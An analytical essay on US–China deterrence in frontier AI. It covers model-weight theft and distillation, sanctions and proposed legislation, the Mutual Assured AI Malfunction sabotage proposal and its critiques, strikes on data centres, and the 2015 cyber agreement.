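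Clapper's reaction reflects a general problem with punishing espionage. All the major powers spy, and international law does not clearly forbid it. A government that announces harsh penalties for espionage invites others to impose them on its own spies. American officials try to avoid this problem by distinguishing spying for national security from stealing for the benefit of companies. That distinction is hard to apply to frontier AI, because the same model can write a company's software and help an army plan. A Chinese official could reasonably describe the theft of such a model's weights as ordinary intelligence work.

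The losses from spying are also hard to see, whereas the damage is obvious when a rival shuts down a data centre, and the public will expect a response. A developer may never find out that a rival has copied its model, and even if it does, it can't easily show what the theft cost. A penalty large enough to deter such thefts would look out of proportion to any harm the government could demonstrate.

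### Deterrence or constant contact?

The political scientist Joseph Nye argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that people expect too much of cyber deterrence because they compare it with nuclear deterrence, which has to work every time. He thought crime was a better comparison, since governments deter only some of it and still find the effort worthwhile. Nye counted four ways to discourage an attack:

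- Punishment threatens costs afterwards, which is the *a* × *R* in the inequality.
- Denial makes success less likely or more expensive, so it lowers *p* or raises *k*.
- Entanglement means that an attack would hurt the attacker too, for instance through trade, whether or not anyone identifies it.
- Norms damage the reputation of a state that breaks them, although only if others find out.

Nye concluded that deterrence depends on who the attacker is and what it wants to do. This view fits the fact that great powers hack each other constantly but have not used cyber attacks to black out each other's cities. It is also hard to disprove, because a state might refrain from such an attack out of fear of retaliation or because it has had no reason to make one.

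In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that deterrence is a poor guide to most of what happens in cyberspace. Because networks keep rivals in constant contact, they argue, a state can make small gains every day without doing anything serious enough to justify retaliation. A victim that responds only to serious attacks lets those gains accumulate. They recommend persistent engagement, which means continually finding a rival's hackers, exposing their tools and disrupting their servers. US Cyber Command adopted this approach in 2018. On the day of that year's midterm elections, it reportedly cut off the internet connection of a Russian company that spread political propaganda.

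Persistent engagement tries to lower *p* and raise *k* through action rather than the threat of punishment. Critics worry that it worsens the cybersecurity dilemma, because it requires breaking into rivals' networks. Fischerkeller and colleagues reply that rivals in constant contact learn each other's limits and mostly keep to them.

The better theory for AI depends on what a rival is taking. Distillation and the theft of know-how continue for months, and the losses add up, so disrupting them halfway still limits the damage. But a rival needs to steal a model's weights only once, and disabling its servers a week later wouldn't get the weights back. If the defences fail, only the fear of punishment could have prevented the theft.

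### How large would the penalty have to be?

In the earlier example, a state spends $50 million on an attack with a 10% chance of stealing a model worth $10 billion to it. It also faces a 30% chance of a $1 billion penalty. The table shows when the attack stops being worthwhile, and what happens if a closer race doubles the model's value.

| What the defender changes | Model worth $10 billion | Model worth $20 billion |
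|---|---|---|
| Only the penalty | $3.2 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Only the chance of punishment | 95% | Impossible |
| Only the chance of success | 3.5% | 1.75% |
| Chances of success and punishment | 5% and 45% | 2.5% and 45% |

The United States could impose a $3.2 billion penalty on China by restricting trade. China sold it about $440 billion of goods in 2024. If Chinese exporters keep a tenth of their sales as profit, blocking $32 billion of those goods, or about 7%, would cost them $3.2 billion. But American importers would suffer too, and they would want proof of the attack, which the government might prefer to keep secret. The penalty would also have to grow as the value of a lead in AI rose.

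Cutting the chance of success to 3.5% is difficult for a different reason, because the leading developers are probably around SL3 on RAND's scale and the defences that would stop a determined state take years to build. Once built, though, these defences work without anyone having to identify the attacker or decide to retaliate. They also work against a state that has already been punished and has no further penalty to fear.

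The last row of the table is the most encouraging, because it shows that the original $1 billion penalty would be just enough to deter an attack if better security halved the chance of success and better investigation raised the chance of punishment to 45%. Each of these improvements is easier to achieve than the one needed if either method were used alone. Against a state, I still expect security to matter more than the threat of punishment, because governments have more control over how well they protect a model than over whether a rival believes their threats.

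The calculation is different for a company that distils a rival's AI model. Suppose a campaign costs $10 million, has an 80% chance of success and would be worth $200 million. The expected gain is $160 million, or $150 million after the cost of the campaign. Developers can see the traffic to their own models, so suppose the chance of punishment could reach 50%. A penalty of $300 million would then be enough to deter the company. Losing its American customers, cloud services or investors could easily cost a large AI developer that much.

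### What American penalties have achieved

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, the first time it had charged another state's hackers. None of the officers has stood trial. The charges were part of the pressure that preceded a 2015 agreement between the two countries. Such charges can stop officers from travelling and may embarrass their government, but they don't seem to deter hackers who stay in their own country.

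Governments can sanction people whom their police can't arrest. On October 19, 2026, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities over Linwei Ding's theft from Google: Ding's own company, Zhisuan, the Beijing investment firm MiraclePlus, and three related funds, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan its first funding in return for a stake. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, freezes the funds' American property and bars Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or debt.

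These penalties might make other Chinese investors ask where a founder's technology came from. They give an intelligence service little reason to hold back, since no court has found that one was involved. They were also slow. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) dates the first theft to May 2022 and Ding's arrest to March 2024, so the sanctions came almost four and a half years after the theft began. A frontier model would have been superseded several times in that period.

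The seizure of two hacking platforms in August 2026 took even longer. QScan searched the internet for poorly protected devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through those devices, so an attack could appear to come from another country or from near the victim. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms Operated and Used by China* (2026) says a Chinese state-sponsored group employed by Nanjing Xinjiuwei ran both platforms. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate.

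*US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that hackers had been using the tools, and investigators had been studying them, since 2018. The hackers exploited devices in more than 130 countries. Both tools relied on a few internet domains written into their code, so they stopped working when the FBI seized those domains.

Deterrence worked poorly over these eight years, because the hackers evidently did not expect to suffer much. Persistent engagement also did poorly. The United States adopted it in the year the platforms appeared, and they survived until an attack on the Senate in 2026, though investigators may have chosen to watch the group for part of that time to learn who its customers were. The seizure set the group back, since it must now build new tools. But American authorities also disrupted two other networks of infected devices in 2024 and removed Chinese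 spying software from thousands of computers in 2025. The need to keep doing this suggests that Chinese hackers accept such losses as a routine part of their work.

### Volt Typhoon as a threat

The United States also has to consider how China might respond to punishment. In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The networks belonged to communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and often held little worth stealing. The agencies concluded that the group had gained access so that it could disrupt the networks in a crisis or war. China denies this and has called the group an American invention.

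The intrusions may be preparation for a war over Taiwan or a warning meant to prevent one. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a December 2024 meeting in Geneva had alluded to the hacking. Most of the Americans present took the indirect remarks as an admission and as a warning about supporting Taiwan.

Hidden access to a network is hard to use as a threat because it can't deter victims who don't know about it, and those who find out will try to remove the intruder. China may have avoided part of this problem because American officials publicised its intrusions. The officials could say that China had got into some networks but could not promise that they had found every one.

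Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure matters for AI because data centres need a lot of electricity, and because it makes American threats of punishment less credible. If the United States wanted to disable Chinese computers in response to the theft of a model, it would have to consider that China might switch off power or water in an American city. Fear of similar retaliation presumably restrains China too. Volt Typhoon has not caused any known blackout, which is consistent with deterrence working against destructive attacks, even though American threats failed to keep the group out.

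### American policy on distillation

Most of the US government's recent threats over AI concern distillation. On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Its promises are mostly defensive, although AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) described it as a vow to crack down. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration will tell developers what it knows about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. Its only promise about punishment is to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

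A later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, also focuses on defence. It directs the Pentagon and the NSA to help willing companies protect frontier models from theft and copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal for NIST to help developers resist distillation.

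The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, comes closer to a threat. Two Republican members introduced the bill in the US House of Representatives on April 15. It would give the government 180 days to identify who had extracted abilities from American models and require a public list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a special licence to receive American technology. The president could also choose to freeze the attackers' American assets.

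According to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0. It had apparently not become law by November 15, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. Supporters might attach it to the annual defence bill, but they will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

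Yam News' *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (2026), a Taiwanese report, describes critics' concerns that the bill's definition of the offence relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list, so that it does not simply repeat American developers' allegations. Both changes would help deterrence, because a company is more likely to obey a rule if it knows what the rule forbids and expects punishment only for breaking it.

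Just Security's earlier article proposes a sequence of penalties. The US government would start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If the attacks continued, it would bar American cloud companies from providing them with computing power to train AI, and would sanction the executives and account brokers involved. Finally, it would freeze the companies' assets and cut them off from American business. At each stage, the government would promise to end the pressure if the companies met stated conditions, which general chip controls don't do.

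The case of Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, suggests that putting a company on the US Entity List might not be enough to deter it. The United States listed the company in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, according to Just Security, but American agencies allege that it was distilling American models by mid-2026. This is a weak test of deterrence because the listing was not for distillation, and a company already on the list has less to lose. Just Security also cites evidence that other listed companies set up new subsidiaries within weeks to continue restricted business.

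Washington has been reluctant to take even that step. In June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). By mid-October, Washington had not added any company to the list over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

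A Chinese executive would see repeated accusations and almost no consequences. Just Security defends giving the president discretion over sanctions, because he can offer to withhold them in exchange for better behaviour. But discretion also lets China bargain the penalty away in talks on unrelated matters, such as trade. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, argues that NSTM-4 needs specific accountability measures and a policy linking distillation to chip access.

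### Does the United States need a deterrence strategy for AI?

Gekker and colleagues asked experts from industry, government and civil society to rate dozens of possible AI security projects. The experts rated a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important. As Gekker and colleagues describe it, the strategy would have two parts. A detailed and largely secret document would set out how American agencies should respond to different attacks, such as stealing model weights or sabotaging a data centre. In a shorter public statement, the government would warn rivals without committing itself to an exact response. No office is currently responsible for producing either.

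The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 14 experts attended the workshop, and they did not all rate every project. They scored projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to reflect the description attached to each. On the converted scale, the deterrence strategy averaged 46.89, just ahead of sharing threat intelligence with AI developers, which came second with 46.75.

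The published averages and spread of the scores are enough to work out the individual scores. Nine experts rated the deterrence strategy, giving it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Twelve rated intelligence sharing, giving it five 5s, six 4s and a 3. On the original scale, the deterrence strategy averaged 4.0 and intelligence sharing 4.3, so the order reverses. If one expert had given the deterrence strategy a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen from first place to seventh.

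Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small and that the converted scale may exaggerate extreme ratings. The strategy also missed their top ten for cost-effectiveness, partly because it would take so much effort to produce. Several well-informed people think it is very important, and others disagree. But writing the strategy would be cheap compared with building SL5 data centres, and it would force officials to decide in advance what they were willing to do.

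### Could punishment make things worse?

Punishing an attack risks escalation, especially if the response is another cyber attack, which the attacker may see as a new attack. Tools like QTRouter could also lead a government to punish the wrong country. Gekker and colleagues want responses that hurt the attacker but remain proportionate. Sanctions are less likely than sabotage to cause escalation, because everyone can see what they are and the government can lift them. A government that publicly declares AI companies to be strategic assets also takes a risk, because it reveals to rivals which targets matter and may suggest that they are vulnerable.

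China can also retaliate economically. American AI developers sell little in China, but American industry depends on Chinese minerals, and the United States has hardly any capacity to separate the heavy rare earths used in powerful magnets. Just Security accepts the risk and recommends preparing for it, tying each penalty to documented conduct and stating how the companies could get it lifted. The decision to hold off on blacklisting DeepSeek suggests that the danger is real, and to that extent China has deterred American punishment more successfully than the United States has deterred distillation. Developing other sources of these minerals might therefore add more credibility to American threats than another memorandum would.

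The United States is also open to the charge of hypocrisy, because American developers trained their models on other people's work and American agencies spy on Chinese technology companies. Just Security replies that copyright holders can sue American developers in American courts, and that the government's case rests on national security, not on the companies' innocence. National security is a good reason for the United States to protect itself, but it is less likely to persuade other countries to join in the punishment. China could use the same argument to justify stealing an American model that it regards as a military threat.

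## Would mutual threats of sabotage keep the competition stable?

Mutual threats of sabotage could discourage an open attempt to dominate AI, at least while such an attempt depends on a few enormous data centres. They are less likely to keep the competition stable for years, because neither the United States nor China can reliably tell how close the other is to a dangerous lead, or be sure that sabotage would do more than delay its rival.

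### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Their argument has four steps:

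1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival. A rival that controlled it might invent weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and a rival that lost control of it would endanger everyone.
2. Other states would notice an attempt to build it, because the project would need vast data centres and intelligence agencies already watch for them.
3. Those states could disable the project through hackers, insiders or, in the last resort, missiles. Protecting it against all of these would be slow and expensive.
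4. A state that expects to lose the project will therefore not try for dominance.

The first step depends on a large gap between the rivals. CAISI estimates that America leads by eight months, which at today's pace of research would not let one country dominate the other. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. If that made research ten times as fast, the leader could do the equivalent of almost seven years of research at today's pace before a rival eight months behind began its own recursion.

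In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney found it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. Hendrycks replied that it was both. He thinks states can already spy on and cripple each other's largest AI projects, and that they should try to keep it that way.

### From spying to missiles

The threatened sabotage would become more severe in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder.

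| Step | Example | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | An employee reports on a developer's next training run | It stops nothing |
| Covert sabotage | Hackers make a training run fail | The victim may blame a fault and miss the warning |
| Open cyber attack | Hackers shut down a data centre's power | The victim can repair the damage and retaliate |
| Physical attack | Missiles hit the data centre | It is plainly an act of war |
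| Wider hostilities | Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | The war may spread out of control |

Escalating gradually gives the other side chances to back down and gives the attacker time to find out whether milder methods work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the last step of escalation changes deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment.

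Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the arrangement stable. States would explain in advance which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and learn to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. They would also accept inspections and avoid making their AI projects too hard to sabotage. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is the precedent for this last idea. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

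### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop a rival's AI project before it is complete, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack.

| | Nuclear retaliation | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
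| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards a dangerous lead |
| How visible the trigger is | Radar and satellites usually detect missiles | Outsiders have to infer it |
| Whether the response would work | Almost certainly | Unknown |
| What happens if nobody responds | The attack has still happened | The rival may gain permanent dominance |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He says that nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the basis of the system.

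Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference but deny that it is a flaw. They argue that MAIM does not depend on surviving a first strike or identifying an attacker, since a project that fails through anonymous sabotage has still failed. They compare the approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is not very reassuring, because the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and was at war with Iran by March 2026, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

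The proposal's supporters have not always distinguished clearly between threatening an AI project and threatening the country behind it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the three people who wrote the original paper, says that a rival's destabilising project must "provoke retaliation". A Chinese official who read that could reasonably wonder whether the United States was threatening only the project or China more broadly.

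### When would a state strike?

If a government's spies report that its rival is close to a decisive lead, the government can strike, race to catch up, or wait for better information. In the invented scores below, 0 represents the present situation and −100 represents domination by the rival.

| What the government does | The report is right | The report is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | −40 | −30 |
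| Races | −70 | −10 |
| Waits | −100 | 0 |

If *q* is the probability that the report is right, the expected scores are −30 − 10*q* for striking, −10 − 60*q* for racing and −100*q* for waiting. Waiting is best if *q* is below 25%, racing is best between 25% and 40%, and striking is best above 40%. If *q* were between 40% and 50%, this government would therefore strike even though it thought the report was probably wrong, because being dominated is much worse than attacking by mistake.

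The value of *q* depends on how often the spies raise false alarms. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival is close, and that the spies would notice 90% of the time. If they also raise the alarm in 10% of harmless cases, a report has an even chance of being right. The government then strikes, and half of its strikes hit a harmless project. If they raise false alarms in 20% of harmless cases, a report is right one time in three, so the government races instead. At 40%, a report is right one time in five, and the government ignores it.

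Moderately bad intelligence leads states to attack by mistake, while very bad intelligence makes their threats to attack unconvincing. If only 1% of harmless cases set off a false alarm, an alarm would be right 91% of the time, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) needs intelligence of roughly that quality.

### Can either side see what the other is doing?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that mutual threats of sabotage can keep the competition stable. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count but may be poor measures of progress. A new algorithm or a better way of using data could matter more. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might also mistake this for a dash towards superintelligence.

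Arnold's example of a missed signal is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised American officials and developers in January 2025. China's small share of the world's AI computing power would also suggest a much wider gap than there is, since its models trail American ones by only a few months.

Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it, that research takes place at many companies and sites, and that governments might spread false information about their progress. Spying on a rival can also turn into theft, which may speed up the race.

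Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, since states will spy on each other and fear sudden breakthroughs either way. They expect MAIM to help, because a state that can threaten a rival's project can demand inspections.

MIRI finds this circular, because a state's threat can't deter a rival unless the state can see when the rival has gone too far, yet the state is supposed to gain that ability by making the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, though that would be closer to blackmail than to self-defence.

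Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the race itself creates the fear, but a policy of preventive sabotage changes how a government responds to an ambiguous report. Officials may well wait if they have no such policy, whereas those who have one also have plans ready, a public commitment to act and a reason to suspect that the rival has the same plans. Arnold describes how this can lead each side to attack because it expects the other to attack first.

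### Where is the line?

A nuclear strike is a single event, whereas AI improves in many small steps. A rival can therefore keep advancing without taking any step big enough to justify an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing" problem.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They add that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But an attack that blacks out a country is easy to recognise, while outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its research an AI company has automated.

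Drawing the line at full autonomy may also be too late. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the research almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research as a whole then runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. At 50% it is twice as fast, at 80% five times and at 90% ten times. The step from 80% to 90% doubles the speed without any visible change to the buildings or computers. By then the developer might be gaining years on its rivals without having crossed the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose.

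MIRI has a similar worry, and adds that an autonomous research project might take only days or weeks to produce something decisive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts give months to years. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. A foreign government could monitor factories and data centres far more easily than code. But such a line would also prevent a good deal of harmless and useful AI, and both countries crossed it long ago.

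### Would sabotage stop a determined rival?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project, not end it. Developers can restore the last good copy of a model, and even Stuxnet left most of its target's centrifuges working. In the war games that MIRI cites, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both countries continued at a slower pace.

A threat of delay may not deter a state that expects to win everything if its project succeeds. If success scores 100, losing the project scores −20 and the present situation scores 0, a state that can keep what it has by holding back will still go ahead unless sabotage has at least an 83% chance of succeeding. RAND researchers, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raised a harsher objection that stopping voluntarily is essentially as bad for a state as losing the project to an attack. If holding back also scores −20, going ahead is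 worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a fair answer to the RAND objection. The threat applies to particularly dangerous methods, so a state that gives up an intelligence recursion can keep its other AI research and the income from it. They also argue that delay is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection instead of research, shows that others are serious, and leaves time to negotiate.

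Dispersing data centres makes sabotage harder. If each attack on a data centre has an independent 90% chance of success, an attacker has a 73% chance of disabling every site when there are three, but only a 12% chance when there are twenty. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state might train a model across many small sites or put its data centres underground.

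Hendrycks and Khoja think data centres will stay difficult to protect from sabotage for some time. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily bury them. The supply of chips also passes through a few fragile bottlenecks, so an attacker could disrupt it for months or years. If a rival spent years fortifying its data centres while refusing inspections, others would at least have good evidence of its intentions.

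Better methods may gradually undermine that reply. Suppose they cut the computing a particular model needs to a third each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, few enough to hide in an ordinary warehouse. The most advanced projects would probably stay large, because developers also use better methods to build stronger models. But if a fixed level of ability were dangerous, a state could eventually reach it in secret.

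### Would anyone risk war over it?

An attack meant to prevent domination could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a very damaging cyber attack. China might decide that it feared nuclear retaliation more than the possibility of American domination, in which case its threat of sabotage would not deter the United States. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues feared instead that both countries would watch each other so anxiously that they created a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

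Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for total dominance the real act of aggression. They also argue that frightened states would not become passive if they lost the option of sabotage. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might turn to outright war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.

How much a state should fear superintelligence depends on whether it would defeat nuclear weapons. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon thinks it would not, because a disarming first strike would have to work perfectly without a realistic test, against an opponent that can use decoys, move its weapons and keep its controls off the internet. In the same volume, Karl Mueller of RAND warns that leaders act on what they believe, so even a technical fantasy could cause a war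 if they took it seriously.

Mazarr sees little sign of that belief so far. In early 2026, he wrote that most reports say Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think widespread use of AI matters as much as having the best model. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many steps, so there would be no single moment when a rival must act or lose for good.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Oscar Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that the whole argument holds.

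These figures are personal guesses. If each were ten points lower, the result would be 15%, and if each were ten points higher, it would be 39%. But Delaney's estimate does show how someone can find every step of the argument plausible and still expect MAIM to fail.

### What 2026 has shown

The events of 2026 have mostly strengthened doubts about whether rivals can observe each other's progress in AI. For example, the models that found weaknesses in widely used encryption were unreleased. Chinese intelligence may have known about them before the public did, but neither the size of a data centre nor a published test score showed what the models could do.

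AI also does a growing share of AI research, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell assisted research from autonomous research. In April 2025, MIRI asked why nobody had yet seen threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, beyond export controls. Twenty months and several generations of models later, no case between the United States and China is publicly known. This is good news if the two governments fear retaliation or do not believe that dominance is near, but they may instead be sabotaging each other secretly.

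Physical attacks on data centres, however, have already happened. Early on March 1, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with drones, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute. Amazon said that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site, in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site, according to *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn describes the attacks as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

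The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery services across the region and showed how exposed data centres are. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment, without hitting the computers.

RUSI thinks Iran probably wanted to harm the Gulf states and American companies, send a message to supporters of the American military, and disrupt daily life. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and it probably did not know whether the sites did military work. Amazon limited the damage by advising its customers to move their work to data centres in other regions. A training run that filled an entire site would be harder to move.

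Iran's Revolutionary Guard then named 18 American companies as "legitimate military targets", and on April 1 Iranian missiles hit the headquarters of a Bahraini telecoms company that housed Amazon equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center*. The Guard also said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but that is only its own claim. The Next Web (2026) reported that on April 3 the Guard threatened Stargate, OpenAI's huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure. OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded that no attack on the site had yet happened.

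The Stargate threat is the closest public example of a state using the vulnerability of a major AI site to influence a rival, though it was a threat to attack the data centre as punishment. Wildeford and Delaney argued in 2025 that governments regarded missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, a claim that is now harder to defend. But Iran was already at war, and its targets were in countries without nuclear weapons. China would take a far greater risk by attacking a data centre in Virginia in peacetime.

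### Security against theft weakens the threat

MAIM requires each side's AI projects to remain open to the other's spies and saboteurs. SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale, is meant to keep both out. Delaney concludes that people who want MAIM to work should not pursue SL5. People who would prefer the United States to race should instead strengthen its data centres and promise severe retaliation for any attack.

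Strong computer security would remove the mildest forms of sabotage first. If hackers could no longer get into a training run, a frightened rival would have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles. A state that kept its networks easy to penetrate might therefore be safer from physical attack.

It would be strange to ask a company with a model worth billions of dollars to leave its network open to Chinese saboteurs, because Chinese thieves could also get in, and probably other countries' thieves as well. Hendrycks suggested in his reply to Wildeford and Delaney that stealing a model's weights is arguably a kind of maiming, because it narrows the gap between the rivals. Theft might make domination less likely. But in the race models of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrower gap also pushes the leader to neglect safety, so theft could raise the risk of losing control of the AI, which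 is one of the dangers MAIM is supposed to prevent.

A developer could reduce the conflict by guarding the weights closely while leaving its power and cooling equipment above ground, in a remote place where an attack would kill few people. Rivals would then need another way to see what the project was doing, such as inspections, and most of the sabotage still open to them would be violent.

Mazarr would abandon mutual vulnerability. Under his proposal, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and hide, disperse and defend their data centres so that no attack could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that the country could get through the development of advanced AI without a disaster, whoever was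 ahead.

Resilience seems the better approach if Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually, because neither side would have much reason to strike and both would gain from being hard to hurt. Resilience looks worse if an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into one of years. A government that saw its rival hiding and fortifying data centres might think the rival was preparing to pull far ahead, and a promise not to attack would not address that fear.

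American developers have not yet had to choose, because a capable state can probably still get into their networks, whether or not Washington wants it to. They will face the choice in practice if they come close to SL5.

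## Can rival states agree to leave each other's AI systems alone?

The United States and China can probably agree to warn each other about AI accidents and not to attack a few systems that neither wants to see fail. A promise not to steal each other's models would be much harder to keep, because the temptation is strong and the victim may never notice the theft. The two governments made a similar promise in 2015, and within about three years American officials were saying China had broken it.

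### The 2015 agreement

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced an agreement on hacking. The White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) says that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property over computer networks to give companies a commercial advantage. The governments also promised to help with each other's investigations of malicious hacking. Ministers would review this cooperation twice a year, with a hotline for disputes between reviews.

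The promise left both sides free to spy for national security, did not mention sabotage, and included no inspections or penalties. Whether a theft broke the promise depended on the thief's purpose, so a Chinese agency that stole a frontier model's weights for the army would arguably comply with the wording, even if a Chinese company later benefited.

The best public evidence of what happened next comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It reviewed 72 groups that FireEye thought were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, these groups carried out 262 successful intrusions that FireEye found, 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that the number had fallen by 90% in two years. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage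 operations at an all-time low* (2016) reported that security companies saw no more than ten attacks a month in 2016.

The agreement can't explain most of this, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. Just before Xi's visit there was a further drop, which FireEye thought China might have arranged to avoid embarrassment. A news report carried by NDTV described the drop that summer as the most dramatic. The negotiations may therefore have contributed to the decline even if the final text did not.

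There are several other explanations:

- Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes.
- In 2013 a company that FireEye later bought had publicly traced years of theft to a particular Chinese army unit.
- The United States charged five Chinese officers in 2014, and in the summer of 2015 it was reportedly preparing sanctions.
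- The hackers may have become harder to detect. FireEye described them in 2016 as fewer but more focused, and still successful.

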